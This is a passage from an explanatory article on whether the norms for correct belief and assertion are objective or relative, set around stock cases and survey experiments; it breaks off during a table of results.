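# Are the standards for correct belief and assertion objective or relative to norms?

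## What does it mean to call a belief or an assertion correct?

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and reasons for belief. One of its questions is what a person needs before they may believe something or tell it to someone else. Truth might be enough, or good reasons, or the person might need knowledge. A rule that answers this question is called an epistemic norm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, the present debate began when Timothy Williamson proposed in 1996 that a single norm governs all assertions. Some philosophers agree that one rule binds every speaker. Others think the rule changes with the situation or with the person who is judging, and a few doubt that there is any fact about which rule is right. Most of them take truth itself for granted. They accept that a car either is or is not in the street, but they can still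 disagree about who has the right to say that it is.

### The parked car

In a stock example from Jonathan Vogel's *Are There Counterexamples to the Closure Principle?* (1990), a driver parked a car on a side street in a big city a few hours ago and remembers exactly where. Vogel expected most readers to say that the driver knows where the car is. But thieves take hundreds of cars in American cities every day, and Vogel thought many people would deny that the driver knows that nobody has stolen this one.

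Patrick Greenough, in *Truth-Relativism, Norm-Relativism and Assertion* (2011), turned the case into a short conversation, given here with a few details filled in. Someone parks in the evening and tells a friend over breakfast that the car is parked outside. The friend answers that there may be car thieves about. On reflection, the speaker cannot rule out theft and no longer feels able to say flatly that the car is there.

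In Greenough's case, the friend's reminder gives the speaker no new evidence. If the friend had mentioned that thieves broke into three cars on that street at midnight, the speaker would have new evidence, and the change of mind would not be puzzling. But the speaker's strength of epistemic position (how good their evidence and access to the facts are) is the same before and after the reminder, even though the remark seemed fine before it and seems rash after it.

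People differ over such cases. In *An Open and Shut Case*, John Turri gave members of the American public a story about a man named Maxwell, who has parked in space C8 at work. An assistant mentions that car theft sometimes happens. Maxwell thinks for a moment and replies that his car is still in C8 and has not been stolen. Asked which description fitted Maxwell best, 25 of 40 participants chose the one saying he knows that the car is in C8 but does not know that it hasn't been stolen, and 13 chose the one saying he knows both. When Maxwell looked out of the window before answering, 34 of another 40 participants credited him with knowing both. Turri asked what Maxwell knew, not whether he was entitled to answer as he did, so the split bears on entitlement only if knowledge is what entitles people to make assertions.

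### Propositions, beliefs and norms

A proposition is what someone believes or asserts, for example that oranges are citruses. People can assert, doubt, or ask about the same proposition. Someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" utters the words "it is raining" without claiming that it is. An assertion is the act of claiming that a proposition is true, and a belief is the corresponding state of mind. Many philosophers treat belief as the inner counterpart of assertion, so they often propose the same norm for both, though the norms could differ.

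A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). If thieves take one car in ten thousand each day, a figure Greenough uses for illustration, the speaker's credence that the car is still outside might be about 0.9999. A careful speaker had that credence before the friend spoke and still has it afterwards, so whatever went wrong at breakfast need not have been a loss of confidence.

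Justification is a matter of having good enough reasons, and good reasons can mislead, so on the usual view a justified belief can be false. But Clayton Littlejohn (2018), in *Objectivism and subjectivism in epistemology*, counts a belief as justified only if it violates no epistemic norm, so if one of those norms requires truth, no false belief is justified. Unlike justification on the usual view, knowledge is factive, meaning that nobody can know a falsehood. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*, if I know that it is raining in Paris, then it is raining there, but if I merely believe it, I may be wrong.

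A belief may be true and held for good reasons but still not be knowledge. Someone looks at a café clock and concludes that it is 4.35, which it is. But the clock stopped days ago, so the belief is true only by luck.

Three candidate norms matter most. Under the truth norm, one must assert something only if it is true. The justification norm asks for good enough reasons and forgives falsehood. The knowledge norm asks for knowledge. Four versions of the breakfast remark pull them apart:

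| What happened | Truth norm | Justification norm | Knowledge norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car is there, and the speaker remembers parking it | kept | kept | kept, unless the mention of thieves makes a difference |
| Thieves took the car at 3 a.m. | broken | kept | broken |
| The car is there, but the speaker had forgotten where it was and guessed | kept | broken | broken |
| Thieves took the car at 3 a.m., lost their nerve and put it back | kept | kept | broken, if this is luck of the stopped-clock kind |

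The truth norm and the knowledge norm are both factive, meaning that a false assertion can't satisfy either. This is why they yield the same result in the second row, while the justification norm yields a different one.

### Four things "correct" can mean

In the second row, thieves have stolen the car, but the speaker doesn't know this and says that it is parked outside. Is that assertion correct?

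In one sense, what the speaker said is plainly incorrect, because there is no car. Davide Fassio (2011), in *Belief, Correctness and Normativity*, observes that it is natural to call a belief "right" or "correct" when the believed proposition is true. This use of "correct" evaluates the content, and the evaluation would be the same if the speaker had said nothing.

We can also ask whether the speaker's act of saying this met the norm for assertion. The answer depends on what that norm is. If the justification norm is the right one, the speaker correctly asserted something false. In *Should I believe the truth*, Daniel Whiting takes a judgement of correctness to be a judgement that something meets a certain standard. He adds that we may believe or assert what is correct, but have no duty to.

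A defender of the truth norm or the knowledge norm can agree that it would be harsh to blame the speaker for failing to foresee a theft. The philosopher Keith DeRose, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes primary propriety (the speaker followed the rule) from secondary propriety (the speaker had reason to think so). On this account, the speaker who made the remark about the stolen car broke the rule but isn't to blame, and someone who makes a lucky guess follows the truth norm without deserving praise. Critics find the distinction spurious. They argue that if it is all right to speak whenever you reasonably think you are following the rule, then the rule should include that condition.

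Ordinary judgements don't reliably separate blame from rule-breaking. Turri cites earlier experiments in which about half of participants denied that someone had broken a rule when the person had definitely, but blamelessly, broken it. So when a survey participant calls a speaker's remark acceptable, they may mean that the speaker followed the norm, or only that the speaker has a good excuse.

Finally, an assertion can be right or wrong all things considered. Suppose a violent man comes to the door and asks whether the car is outside, to find out whether its owner is home. A false "no" breaks every norm in the table, but it is the right thing to say. An assertion can also be wrong even though the speaker knows it to be true, as when someone betrays a secret.

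In the debate over norms, "correct" normally has the second of these meanings, and philosophers also write "warranted", "proper" or "appropriate" for it. Their evidence consists largely of intuitions about examples, which don't by themselves show which kind of correctness is at issue. Jonathan Kvanvig has argued that these intuitions typically concern what is appropriate all things considered. If so, many of them are not about the epistemic norm.

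### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that standards for belief or assertion are "relative" may mean that the standard varies between situations, that it depends on who is judging, or that no standard is best. The first claim is the most modest, and it does not imply the others.

In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a cook has just defrosted a curry and half remembers making it for a vegan dinner a month ago. The cook can properly tell a guest who mildly dislikes cheese that there is none in it, but should not say so to a guest with a deadly lactose allergy on the basis of the same half-memory. So the standard varies with the situation. But both verdicts may follow from one rule, that a speaker needs as much support as the occasion calls for. *Epistemic norms of assertion and action* calls this sort of requirement a "sliding threshold".

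A doctor, a food critic or a stranger who hears the story ten years later should reach the same two verdicts, because the verdicts depend on the guest's allergy and not on who is judging. The case also leaves open whether one standard is best. One can think that the sliding rule is the best possible rule, and that a cook who ignores the allergy is simply making a mistake.

The car example can show how a standard might depend on the judge. Suppose the breakfast remark comes up in court a month later, and a lawyer insists that the speaker should not have made it without looking out of the window. The friend at the table had thought it perfectly fine. If the breakfast standard applies to breakfast remarks no matter who is judging, the lawyer is wrong. Someone who thinks the standard depends on the judge will say that neither the lawyer nor the friend is mistaken. On this view, each applies the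 standard of their own context of assessment, meaning the situation of the person judging, and neither context has authority over the other. The speaker's situation is the same in both assessments, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

Some standards can be better than others even if no standard is best. A cautious believer avoids some errors that a bold one makes, but misses some truths that the bold one accepts. Perhaps neither policy is best, since the choice depends on how much one minds being wrong compared with being ignorant. But both are better guides to the truth than believing claims because they rhyme.

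The fact that people use different standards establishes none of the three, since some of those people may be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* makes clear that diversity alone does not lead to relativism.

### How much support, and what counts as support

The lawyer and the friend both accept that remembering where one parked is a reason to think the car is there, but they disagree about whether it is reason enough. A third person, an aunt, dreamed that the car was gone and treats her dreams as evidence. Her dispute with the other two is about what counts as evidence, so it would remain however much evidence they required.

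In the famous case of this deeper kind of disagreement, Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine disputed whether the earth goes round the sun, and Bellarmine gave scripture more weight as evidence about the heavens than Galileo did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaepistemology* (2022), Richard Rorty suggested that each man was right by the standards of his own "epistemic grid". Paul Boghossian replied that there is one correct set of principles about what justifies what, and that it binds all rational agents.

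The two kinds of dispute call for different arguments, and winning the first is easily mistaken for winning the second. Hartry Field, in *Epistemology without metaphysics* (2009), notes that most recent relativists about knowledge relativise only the degree of justification that knowledge requires, whereas Field is concerned with the standards of justification themselves.

### The positions

Applied to the breakfast remark, the main views are these.

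1. On the view that there is a single objective norm, one rule (the knowledge norm is the leading candidate) governs every assertion, and whether the speaker met it does not depend on what anybody thinks about the matter.
2. On the context-sensitive view, the speaker's situation fixes what the speaker needs, either because different norms apply in different situations or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion* distinguishes, because one norm makes varying demands.
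3. Norm-relativism, which Greenough defends, keeps truth absolute but lets the context of assessment determine which norm applies, so that the friend and the lawyer can properly hold the same remark to different rules.
4. Truth-relativism puts the relativity into the truth of certain propositions, so that "the speaker knows where the car is" may be true as the friend assesses it and false as the lawyer does, even though the car's whereabouts are not relative to anyone.
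5. Evaluativism, which is Field's view, denies that epistemic norms are correct or incorrect as a matter of straightforward fact, while allowing that some are better than others relative to a person's goals.

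## Is knowledge the one standard for asserting and believing?

Philosophers who think that one rule governs every assertion most often say that the rule requires knowledge. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* recounts, G. E. Moore held that people who assert something imply that they know it, and Peter Unger supported this in 1975 with evidence from ordinary conversation. In *Knowing and asserting*, Williamson (1996) supposed that assertion has rules, as a game does, and examined what this would explain. He concluded that one must assert p only if one knows p, where p is any proposition, and he defended this rule again in his book *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000).

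The words "only if" make this a minimum requirement. Nobody has to go around announcing everything they know, and a speaker who does know may still have good reasons to keep quiet. Williamson compares asserting without knowledge to giving a command without the authority to give it. A private who orders the platoon to take cover may be giving excellent advice, but it isn't a private's order to give. In the same way, someone can have excellent evidence for an assertion and still break the rule by making it. (Williamson calls such an assertion unwarranted. As *Assertion and Its Many Norms* (2017) points out, this is a term of art and doesn't mean "unreasonable".)

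### What "constitutive" adds

Williamson also takes the rule to be constitutive of assertion, roughly as the rules of chess make chess the game it is. If a different rule applied to people's flat statements, those statements would not be assertions.

It is slightly odd to call Williamson's rule, "Assert only what you know", constitutive of assertion, because liars break it all the time and are still making assertions. The philosopher John Searle, whose account of constitutive rules is the standard one, had in mind rules that nobody can break. For example, a chess player who attacks the king but leaves it an escape square hasn't checkmated at all. Marsili (2019), in *The norm of assertion*, clears this up by separating the rule, which liars break, from a definition that mentions it. The definition is that to assert something is to say it while the rule applies to you, and a definition can't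 be broken.

Marsili doubts that calling the knowledge norm "constitutive" then adds much. Williamson uses "essential" in a strict sense, on which any change to a game's rules makes a new game, so every rule of a game is constitutive of it. This includes football's rule that a player who takes a free kick must not touch the ball again until somebody else has, though most people would say that football could drop this rule and still be football. The claim is then only that the knowledge norm applies to speakers because they are asserting, unlike the rule against talking with your mouth full, which applies to them because they are eating. Benton, in *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion*, defends the knowledge norm while staying neutral on its exact status, so the case for the norm can be made without settling whether it is constitutive.

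### "It is raining, but I don't know that it is"

It would be absurd to tell someone, "It is raining, but I don't know that it is." This is puzzling, because the sentence would be true if it were raining and the speaker hadn't noticed. The absurdity arises only when someone asserts the sentence. It makes sense to suppose it, as in "If it is raining but I don't know it, I'll get soaked when I go out."

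If the knowledge norm is correct, nobody can properly assert this sentence. The proof uses two facts about knowledge. First, anyone who knows "A and B" knows A and knows B (philosophers say that knowledge distributes over "and"). Second, knowledge is factive, which means that whatever anyone knows is true.

1. Suppose that a speaker properly asserts "It is raining and I don't know that it is raining". By the knowledge norm, the speaker knows this whole conjunction.
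2. Since knowledge distributes over "and", the speaker knows that it is raining.
3. For the same reason, the speaker knows that they don't know that it is raining.
4. Since knowledge is factive, line 3 implies that the speaker doesn't know that it is raining.
5. Line 4 contradicts line 2, so the supposition was false.

In symbols, with K for "the speaker knows that", K(p ∧ ¬Kp) implies both Kp and K¬Kp, and K¬Kp implies ¬Kp, which contradicts Kp. A similar proof shows that the speaker can't know "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", provided that knowing something involves believing it.

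The truth norm doesn't give this result on its own, since the sentence can be true. The justification norm doesn't obviously give it either. Someone might have good reasons to think that it is raining and also good reasons to think that they don't know it, and according to Benton, most philosophers find this combination perfectly plausible. Some defenders of justification norms argue that they can still explain the absurdity, but they need extra premises.

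However, the proof doesn't cover every sentence that sounds absurd in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from David Sosa about speakers who say, "It is raining, but I don't know whether I know that it is." That sounds bad too, but to assert it properly under the knowledge norm, a speaker would only have to know that it is raining without knowing that they know it. This is contradictory only if everyone who knows something also knows that they know it. "It is raining, but I'm not certain that it is" strikes many people as just as bad as Moore's sentences. If such absurdities reveal the norm, this one suggests that speakers need certainty, as Jason Stanley proposes. Defenders of the knowledge norm don't want to require certainty, so they need another explanation for why this sentence sounds bad, and that explanation might also work for Moore's.

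### Lottery tickets

In an example from Whiting's *Stick to the Facts*, a lottery has sold a million tickets and drawn the winner but not announced the result. Elliot tells Stanley, "Your ticket didn't win." The chance that Elliot is wrong is one in a million, yet many people feel that Elliot isn't entitled to say this. "Your ticket almost certainly didn't win" would be fine.

The driver's credence that the parked car is still outside was about 0.9999, while Elliot's credence that the ticket lost is 0.999999. If a speaker only needed a high enough credence, any threshold that allowed the remark about the car would also allow the remark about the ticket. But only the remark about the car seems fine, at least until somebody mentions thieves. The knowledge norm explains the difference if drivers can know where their cars are but nobody can know from the odds alone that a ticket has lost.

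The truth norm doesn't explain what is wrong with Elliot saying that the ticket lost, even if the norm brings a demand for evidence with it. Williamson thought it would, because of a general principle about responsibility: if you must do something only when some condition holds, you should do it only when you have evidence that the condition holds. For example, if you must not bury the living, you shouldn't bury anybody without evidence that they are dead. Likewise, someone who must assert only truths shouldn't assert anything without evidence that it is true. But Elliot has overwhelming evidence that the ticket lost, and so meets this demand.

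Matthew Weiner, who defends a truth norm, thinks the fault lies in what Elliot's remark suggests. Stanley already knows the odds, so the remark would be pointless unless Elliot had inside information, and by making it Elliot falsely suggests having some. Whiting also defends a truth norm but thinks this explanation fails. Suppose Elliot has inside information that somebody weighted the balls, making Stanley's ticket even less likely to win. The suggestion is then true, but Elliot still shouldn't flatly say that the ticket lost. And in the original case, if the false suggestion were the whole problem, Elliot could fix it by adding "but I have no inside information", which doesn't seem to help.

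The lottery evidence is weaker than the evidence from Moore's sentences, because people's reactions vary. Benton mentions that even some defenders of the knowledge norm don't feel strongly that Elliot's remark is improper, and calls such cases "less probative". Reactions also seem to depend on the remark's purpose. If Stanley is convinced of having won and is about to resign from work, "Don't be crazy: your ticket didn't win" sounds sensible. Whiting replies that Stanley could still answer "You don't know that!", and that the high stakes may override the norm.

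### "How do you know?"

When somebody says that the meeting is at three, it is fair to ask how they know, even though they never said that they knew. People treat "What time is the meeting?" and "Do you know what time the meeting is?" as practically the same question, and those who can't help answer either one with "I don't know". "Do you know that?" is a more aggressive reply to an assertion than "How do you know?", and "You don't know that!" is more aggressive still. All this is what one would expect if knowledge gives speakers the right to assert. On Williamson's view, someone who asks "How do you know?" hints that the speaker may lack authority, and someone who says "You don't know that!" flatly denies that the speaker has it.

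The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this the least compelling of Williamson's arguments. People who ask "How do you know?" are usually satisfied with a good reason. "Are you sure?" and "How can you be certain?" are also natural challenges, so the same reasoning would support a certainty norm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy partly answers this second objection by noting that people can open a conversation with "Do you know whether the meeting is at three?" but not normally with "Are you certain that the meeting is at three?" This gives some reason to favour knowledge over certainty, but little reason to favour it over justification, since a defender of the justification norm can say that "Do you know?" is just the usual way to ask whether somebody has good enough reasons to answer.

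Jonathan Adler's argument, which Benton thinks people have overlooked, more directly targets the justification norm. A detective asserts that Miss Scarlett did it or the weapon was a wrench, leaving open that both are true. A colleague replies that the wrench is too heavy for Miss Scarlett, so they can't both be true. Everyone hears this as helpful. But the reply rules out one way the detective could have been right, so it should lower the probability of the detective's claim if that was below 1. Suppose each half independently has a 0.9 chance of being true. The detective's claim then starts at 0.99. Ruling out the 0.81 chance that both are true leaves a chance of 0.18 out of 0.19, or about 0.95. If detectives assert only what is highly credible, the reply ought to sound like criticism. A defender of justification might answer that 0.95 is still high enough. Whiting observes that the truth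 norm explains the example just as well as the knowledge norm.

One could also accept nearly all of this evidence and still reject the norm. Perhaps people who make assertions represent themselves as knowing, as Moore thought, but no special rule requires them to know. Elliot's fault would then be misleading Stanley, which is wrong for ordinary moral reasons. Benton replies that critics can't just speculate that the data might have another explanation, but have to spell one out and show that it is better. This explanation is fairly well spelled out, but it leaves open why assertions should represent speakers as knowing, a question to which the knowledge norm offers an answer.

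### Four speakers with imperfect luck

The rivals to the knowledge norm look more plausible when we consider ordinary people who are unlucky, or luckier than they deserve, rather than odd sentences. Weiner argues that an assertion must at least be true. Whiting holds that truth is also sufficient, so as far as this norm goes, one may assert p if and only if p is true.

Justification norms come in several versions. Jennifer Lackey's requires that it be reasonable for the speaker to believe p, whether or not the speaker does believe it. Igor Douven's similar version requires p to be rationally credible. In *Assertion, Knowledge, and Lotteries*, Kvanvig also denies that knowledge is the norm. His rule requires the speaker to believe p with the kind of justification that would be enough for knowledge if the belief were true, and not by luck.

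The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses several cases on which these rules differ. In one, the person who read the stopped clock now tells somebody else that it is 4.35. In another, a cat owner tells a friend, "I have a cat at home", not knowing that thieves have just emptied the house and taken the cat. For comparison, someone with no idea of the time might say flatly that it is 4.35 and happen to be right. Another case is Lackey's example of Stella, a teacher who firmly believes in creationism but recognises that the evidence for evolution is stronger. She tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Lackey calls this a selfless assertion, because Stella sets her own belief aside and tells the pupils what the evidence supports.

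| Case | Common intuition | Knowledge norm | Truth norm | Reasonable to believe (Lackey, Douven) | Justified belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped clock | proper | forbids | allows | allows | allows |
| Stolen cat | proper | forbids | forbids | allows | allows |
| Lucky guess | improper | forbids | allows | forbids | forbids |
| Stella | proper | forbids | allows | allows | forbids |

Lackey's rule matches the common intuition in every case, but the knowledge norm matches it only for the lucky guess. The stolen cat case is an even bigger problem for Whiting's version of the truth norm than the table suggests. Under that rule, the owner could properly have said "I have no cat at home", because it was true, even though the owner would have been lying.

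But Lackey's and Douven's rules also allow Elliot's remark about the lottery ticket and some of Moore's absurd sentences, so both philosophers need another explanation of why these seem wrong. They also have to explain what is wrong with a false assertion like the cat owner's, which follows the rule perfectly. One suggestion is that the aim of assertion is truth, so a false assertion can miss that aim without breaking any rule, just as an archer can shoot fairly and miss. Each side's norm therefore easily explains some evidence that the other side has to explain away. Defenders of the knowledge norm mostly do this by appealing to excuses.

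### Does the cat owner need an excuse?

In *Objections and Replies*, Turri calls cases like these probably the most popular and persistent objection to the knowledge account. DeRose and Williamson both give the usual reply, that such assertions have secondary but not primary propriety. The cat owner broke the rule but deserves no blame, having had every reason to think "I know that there's a cat at home". On this view, the critics wrongly infer from the owner's innocence that no rule was broken. Benton adds that people who deny that a blameless person broke a rule will readily agree that the person broke it unintentionally.

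*No Need for Excuses* (Schechter 2017) sets out Williamson's general account of how such excuses work before attacking it. On this account, the norm of keeping promises gives rise to a second norm, to be the sort of person who keeps promises, and a third, to do in any situation what that sort of person would do. Someone who promises to fetch a friend from the airport, but whose car breaks down on the way, has broken the promise but has done everything a reliable promise-keeper would have done. Similarly, the cat owner said what a person who asserts only what they know would have said.

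Schechter objects that an excuse explains why someone escapes blame for an assertion, but not why they ought to make it. When a stranger asks for the time, the person who has just looked at the stopped clock ought to say that it is 4.35, and would deserve criticism for refusing. The driver with the broken-down car has an excuse for leaving the friend at the airport, but nobody thinks the driver ought to have done so.

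A defender can bring in a second norm, such as politeness or helpfulness, to explain why the person should speak. Schechter points out that politeness doesn't explain this, because "I'm very sorry, I cannot help" would be equally polite. Helpfulness is more promising, but Schechter worries that it could also explain the evidence for the knowledge norm, which would make that norm unnecessary. Everyone needs something like helpfulness here, because a rule of the form "assert p only if" never requires anyone to speak. But a justification norm allows the person to give the time, as helpfulness requires, whereas the knowledge norm forbids it, so its defender must explain why helpfulness takes priority.

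Stella is harder to excuse. She can't say that she reasonably took herself to know that humans evolved, since she doesn't believe it. One could loosen the excuse to cover any speaker whose evidence makes it reasonable to think that they know, whether or not they do think so. Schechter considers this repair for a different problem, which is that some speakers aren't sophisticated enough to have thoughts about their own knowledge. It might work for Stella too, but then the condition for having an excuse is very nearly Lackey's rule, and one may wonder why that rule isn't itself the norm.

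Peter Pagin objects more generally that the distinction between primary and secondary propriety makes it too easy to fit any theory to any intuition, because we can't tell from an intuition which kind of propriety it is about. If an assertion seems proper but the theory forbids it, the theorist can say that the intuition is about secondary propriety. The theorist can say the same if a lucky guess seems improper but the theory allows it. This is a good reason not to rely much on the clock and cat examples.

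But the complaint goes a little too far, because what counts as secondarily proper depends on the primary rule, so theorists can't choose it freely. If the primary rule is truth, then it is secondarily proper to say what you have good reason to think is true, and Elliot has excellent reason to think that the ticket lost. So the distinction doesn't help a truth theorist explain why Elliot shouldn't say so, though it does help a knowledge theorist, since Elliot has no good reason to think "I know that it lost". The intuition about lotteries therefore still counts in favour of knowledge for those who share it.

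### There being a reason and having one

Whiting also defends the truth norm by distinguishing between there being a reason for someone to do something and that person having the reason. If a new film is showing, there is a reason for Hayley to go to the cinema, even if she has never heard of the film. She *has* that reason only once she is suitably aware of it. Several leading defenders of the knowledge norm think that having a reason requires knowledge. Suppose Pip has seen what looked like chocolate in a cupboard. It was toy food, but there is real chocolate hidden at the back. When Pip opens the cupboard, it seems wrong to say that he does so because it contains chocolate, although his belief that it does is true and well grounded.

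Whiting applies this to assertion. If p is true, there is a warrant for asserting p (something that makes it all right to assert it), but a speaker has that warrant only if they know p. People who ask "How do you know?" are asking whether the speaker has this warrant. "It is raining, but I don't know that it is" can be true, so there can be a warrant for asserting it. But nobody could have that warrant, since they would have to know the whole sentence, and the earlier proof shows that nobody can. So a truth theorist can explain the same conversations as a knowledge theorist. Whiting thinks people find the knowledge norm attractive because they confuse having a warrant with there being one.

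This brings the two norms rather close together. Both sides can agree that speakers need knowledge to have the warrant for what they say. They still disagree about the lucky guesser, who on Whiting's view says something that meets the standard for assertion but lacks the warrant for saying it. The argument also depends on the principle that having a reason requires knowledge, which Whiting motivates but largely takes for granted. Someone who thinks justified belief is enough for having a reason would conclude that speakers need justification, not knowledge, to have a warrant.

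### From assertion to belief

Many philosophers say that a belief is correct if and only if it is true. In *Non-Modal Normativity and Norms of Belief*, Williamson compares this truth norm with a knowledge norm and an evidence norm, the counterparts for belief of the knowledge and justification norms for assertion. Anyone who knows p has a true belief and good evidence for it, so whoever follows the knowledge norm also follows the other two. Williamson treats each norm as an account of when a belief is defective, so it can apply to animals and very young children, whom it would be silly to blame. The cat owner's belief is false but supported by good evidence, so it is defective by the truth and knowledge norms but not by the evidence norm. The clock-reader's belief is true and supported by good evidence but isn't knowledge, so it is defective only by the knowledge norm.

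Some of the arguments about assertion also apply to belief. Littlejohn thinks people can justifiably believe a newspaper report but can't justifiably believe that a given lottery ticket has lost, even though they should be more confident that the ticket has lost than that the report is accurate. He thinks this is because people know they can't know the result of the lottery from the odds. If he is right, high credence isn't enough to justify belief.

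Schechter doubts that knowledge matters so much. The person who read the stopped clock has a true belief that fits the evidence, and will arrive on time for any appointment. Their belief was true by luck, but plenty of knowledge also involves luck. Somebody who wins a history of the dodo in a raffle can learn from it when people first recorded seeing one. A defender of the knowledge standard will say that these are different kinds of luck, since the raffle only gave the reader access to good evidence, while luck made the clock-reader's belief true. Schechter accepts the difference but finds it hard to see how anything important could depend on it.

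Schechter also warns against inferring the norm for belief from the norm for assertion. Asserting is something people do, while believing is a state they are in, so the better comparison is between asserting and *forming* a belief. He imagines Robinson, who believes out of wishful thinking that there is life on Jupiter's moon Europa, and says so when somebody asks. Schechter thinks that Robinson's mistake was to believe it, and that there is nothing further wrong with saying it. He admits that few philosophers agree. But if he is right, the standard for believing is stricter than the standard for asserting, and proving that knowledge is the norm for one wouldn't prove that it is the norm for the other.

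The truth norm for belief also has a problem if it is stated as "it is permissible to believe p if and only if p is true". Suppose it is raining and Ruth doesn't believe that it is. The proposition "it is raining and Ruth doesn't believe that it is" is then true, so the rule permits Ruth to believe it. But if she believed it, she would believe that it is raining, and the proposition would be false. The rule therefore permits a belief that would be false whenever she held it, which a truth norm shouldn't do. Williamson blames the word "permissible", which shifts attention from the situation Ruth is in to other situations she might be in. He prefers to say only that if somebody believes p, the belief is defective unless p is true. That avoids the problem, but it gives no verdict on beliefs that people don't yet hold. It also never requires anyone to believe anything, so someone with no beliefs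 would comply perfectly.

### The judge who sentenced Agnes

The truth norm and the knowledge norm are both objective, meaning that whether a person meets them depends partly on facts outside that person's mind. Subjectivists accept only norms about how a person's beliefs fit with each other and with the way things appear. Littlejohn argues for objectivism with the case of Agnes. In the version used here, a judge sentences Agnes on evidence that looks conclusive, but somebody has framed her.

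Littlejohn thinks the judge did something wrong, though perhaps nothing blameworthy. If the judge discovered the truth, the judge would owe Agnes some kind of repair that people who had merely read about the trial would not. This suggests that a norm against punishing the innocent applied to the judge all along, even though the judge couldn't have known that it forbade this sentence. Littlejohn adds a requirement that many philosophers find plausible, that people should do what they judge they ought to do. The judge can satisfy it either by punishing Agnes or by not believing "I ought to punish Agnes". Since the judge ought not to punish her, only the second option is left, so the belief was unjustified however good the evidence. Littlejohn sees nothing special about beliefs concerning duty, and concludes that a truth norm for belief in general best explains the case.

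A subjectivist may reply that the judge did the right thing given the evidence, and that judges who harm innocent people still owe them something. Other philosophers reply that a person can justifiably believe that they ought to do something that is in fact wrong.

One could also reverse the argument and say that if the judge justifiably believes that punishment is required, that belief makes it required. Littlejohn has a good reply. In his example, a courier knows that a parcel must go to Ann and has misleading evidence that the woman at the desk is Ann. The courier concludes that the parcel must go to the woman at the desk. If justified beliefs could change what people ought to do, it would be all right to give the parcel to the wrong woman, even though that would prevent the courier from giving it to Ann, which the courier must do.

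Suppose the judge has equally strong evidence against Agnes, who is innocent, and Boris, who is guilty, and the two cases seem alike in every relevant way. Michael Huemer argues, in support of subjectivism, that a perfectly rational person would be equally confident that each is guilty, and that the two propositions must therefore be equally justified. Littlejohn replies that equal confidence doesn't guarantee equal justification, as the lottery and newspaper cases show. He concedes that a subjectivist can accept this about lotteries and still insist that cases which seem alike must be alike in justification, but he sees no reason to accept that without further argument. To some extent the two sides are answering different questions. Before passing sentence, the judge needs to know what to conclude from the available evidence. Someone reviewing the case years later also wants to know whether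 the judge got it right, and for that purpose it matters that Agnes was innocent.

### When you can't yet tell what is true

Even if the objectivists are right that there is one truth norm for everyone, the driver at breakfast can't use it to decide whether to believe that the car is outside. The norm allows the belief if the car is there and forbids it if thieves have taken it, but the driver can't tell which is the case.

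According to Williamson's principle about responsibility, people who must believe only truths should believe only what they have evidence for. This helps a little, but the principle doesn't specify how much evidence they need or what counts as evidence. The friend at breakfast, the lawyer who thinks the driver should have looked out of the window, and the aunt who trusts her dreams can all accept both the truth norm and this principle and still disagree.

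They also cannot settle the matter by counting mistakes. Imagine a thousand drivers, each 95% confident that their car is where they left it. If they all believe that it is, about 950 will be right and 50 will be wrong, but if they all suspend judgement, none will be wrong. "Believe only what is true" therefore favours suspending judgement, and would do so even if the drivers were 99.99% confident. Williamson also describes a second norm, which people violate whenever they fail to believe a truth. If we add it, the believers have 50 false beliefs and 50 missed truths (that the car is gone), while those who suspend judgement have no false beliefs and a thousand missed truths. Which group did better depends on how bad it is to be wrong compared with having no opinion, and we can't work that out from either norm.

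The knowledge norm doesn't remove the difficulty. The cat owner would gladly have followed it, and thought they were doing so. To the owner, knowing that there was a cat at home would have seemed exactly the same as being wrong about it.

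## What standard do ordinary speakers apply?

Philosophers mostly rely on their own intuitions about cases like the stopped clock and the stolen cat, and other people may not share those intuitions. If assertion has a rule, anyone who can hold a conversation should be able to apply it, just as people can spot an ungrammatical sentence without being able to state the rule it breaks. So several researchers have described a speaker who has good evidence for something false and asked members of the public what the speaker should say.

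### Maria's watch

In *The test of truth* (2013), Turri recruited 66 Americans online and told them about Maria, who owns too many watches to remember. She keeps an inventory, which she knows is extremely accurate but not perfect. A dinner guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner, and the inventory lists one. Some participants read that the inventory was right, and others that this was one of the rare cases where it was wrong. Turri then asked whether Maria should tell her guest that she has the watch. When she had it, 3% answered no, compared with over 80% when she didn't, although her evidence was the same in both cases.

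To test whether participants were only worried about the harm a false answer might do, Turri gave 105 other people versions in which the person asking was a curious neighbour, an insurance appraiser or a federal prosecutor. The inventory was wrong in every version, and 71%, 65% and 74% respectively thought Maria shouldn't say that she had the watch. These shares do not differ significantly. Turri concluded that most people apply a factive norm.

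Another version offered seven answers, ranging from "I definitely do have one" to "I definitely don't have one". When the inventory wrongly listed the watch, participants most often chose the answer that Maria *probably* has one, which may be true even if she doesn't. But a surprising number wanted her to contradict the inventory. Turri counts this as support for a factive norm, but it fits the knowledge norm badly, because Maria doesn't know that she lacks the watch and all her evidence suggests that she has it. Participants who want her to say "I don't have one" seem to be hoping she gives the right answer, not applying a rule about what she needs before she speaks.

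### Two meanings of "should"

In *No Knowledge Required*, Reuter and Brössel suspected that Turri's participants took the "should" in the question about Maria as advice about how to achieve her goal. "You should take the earlier train" can be advice of this kind, about how to arrive on time, without suggesting that anyone has forbidden the later train. Maria wants to tell her guest the truth and is about to fail, so in this sense she shouldn't say what she is about to say, whatever the rule for assertion is. Reuter and Brössel also worried that mentioning the inventory's imperfections made Maria's evidence seem too weak.

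They therefore gave 213 English speakers one of four versions. In all of them Maria has already told her guest that she has the watch, relying on a database that was wrong. These are the shares who answered yes:

| | "Should Maria tell her guest …?" | "Was Maria permitted to tell her guest …?" |
|---|---|---|
| Maria knows the database is fallible | 18.5% | 76.9% |
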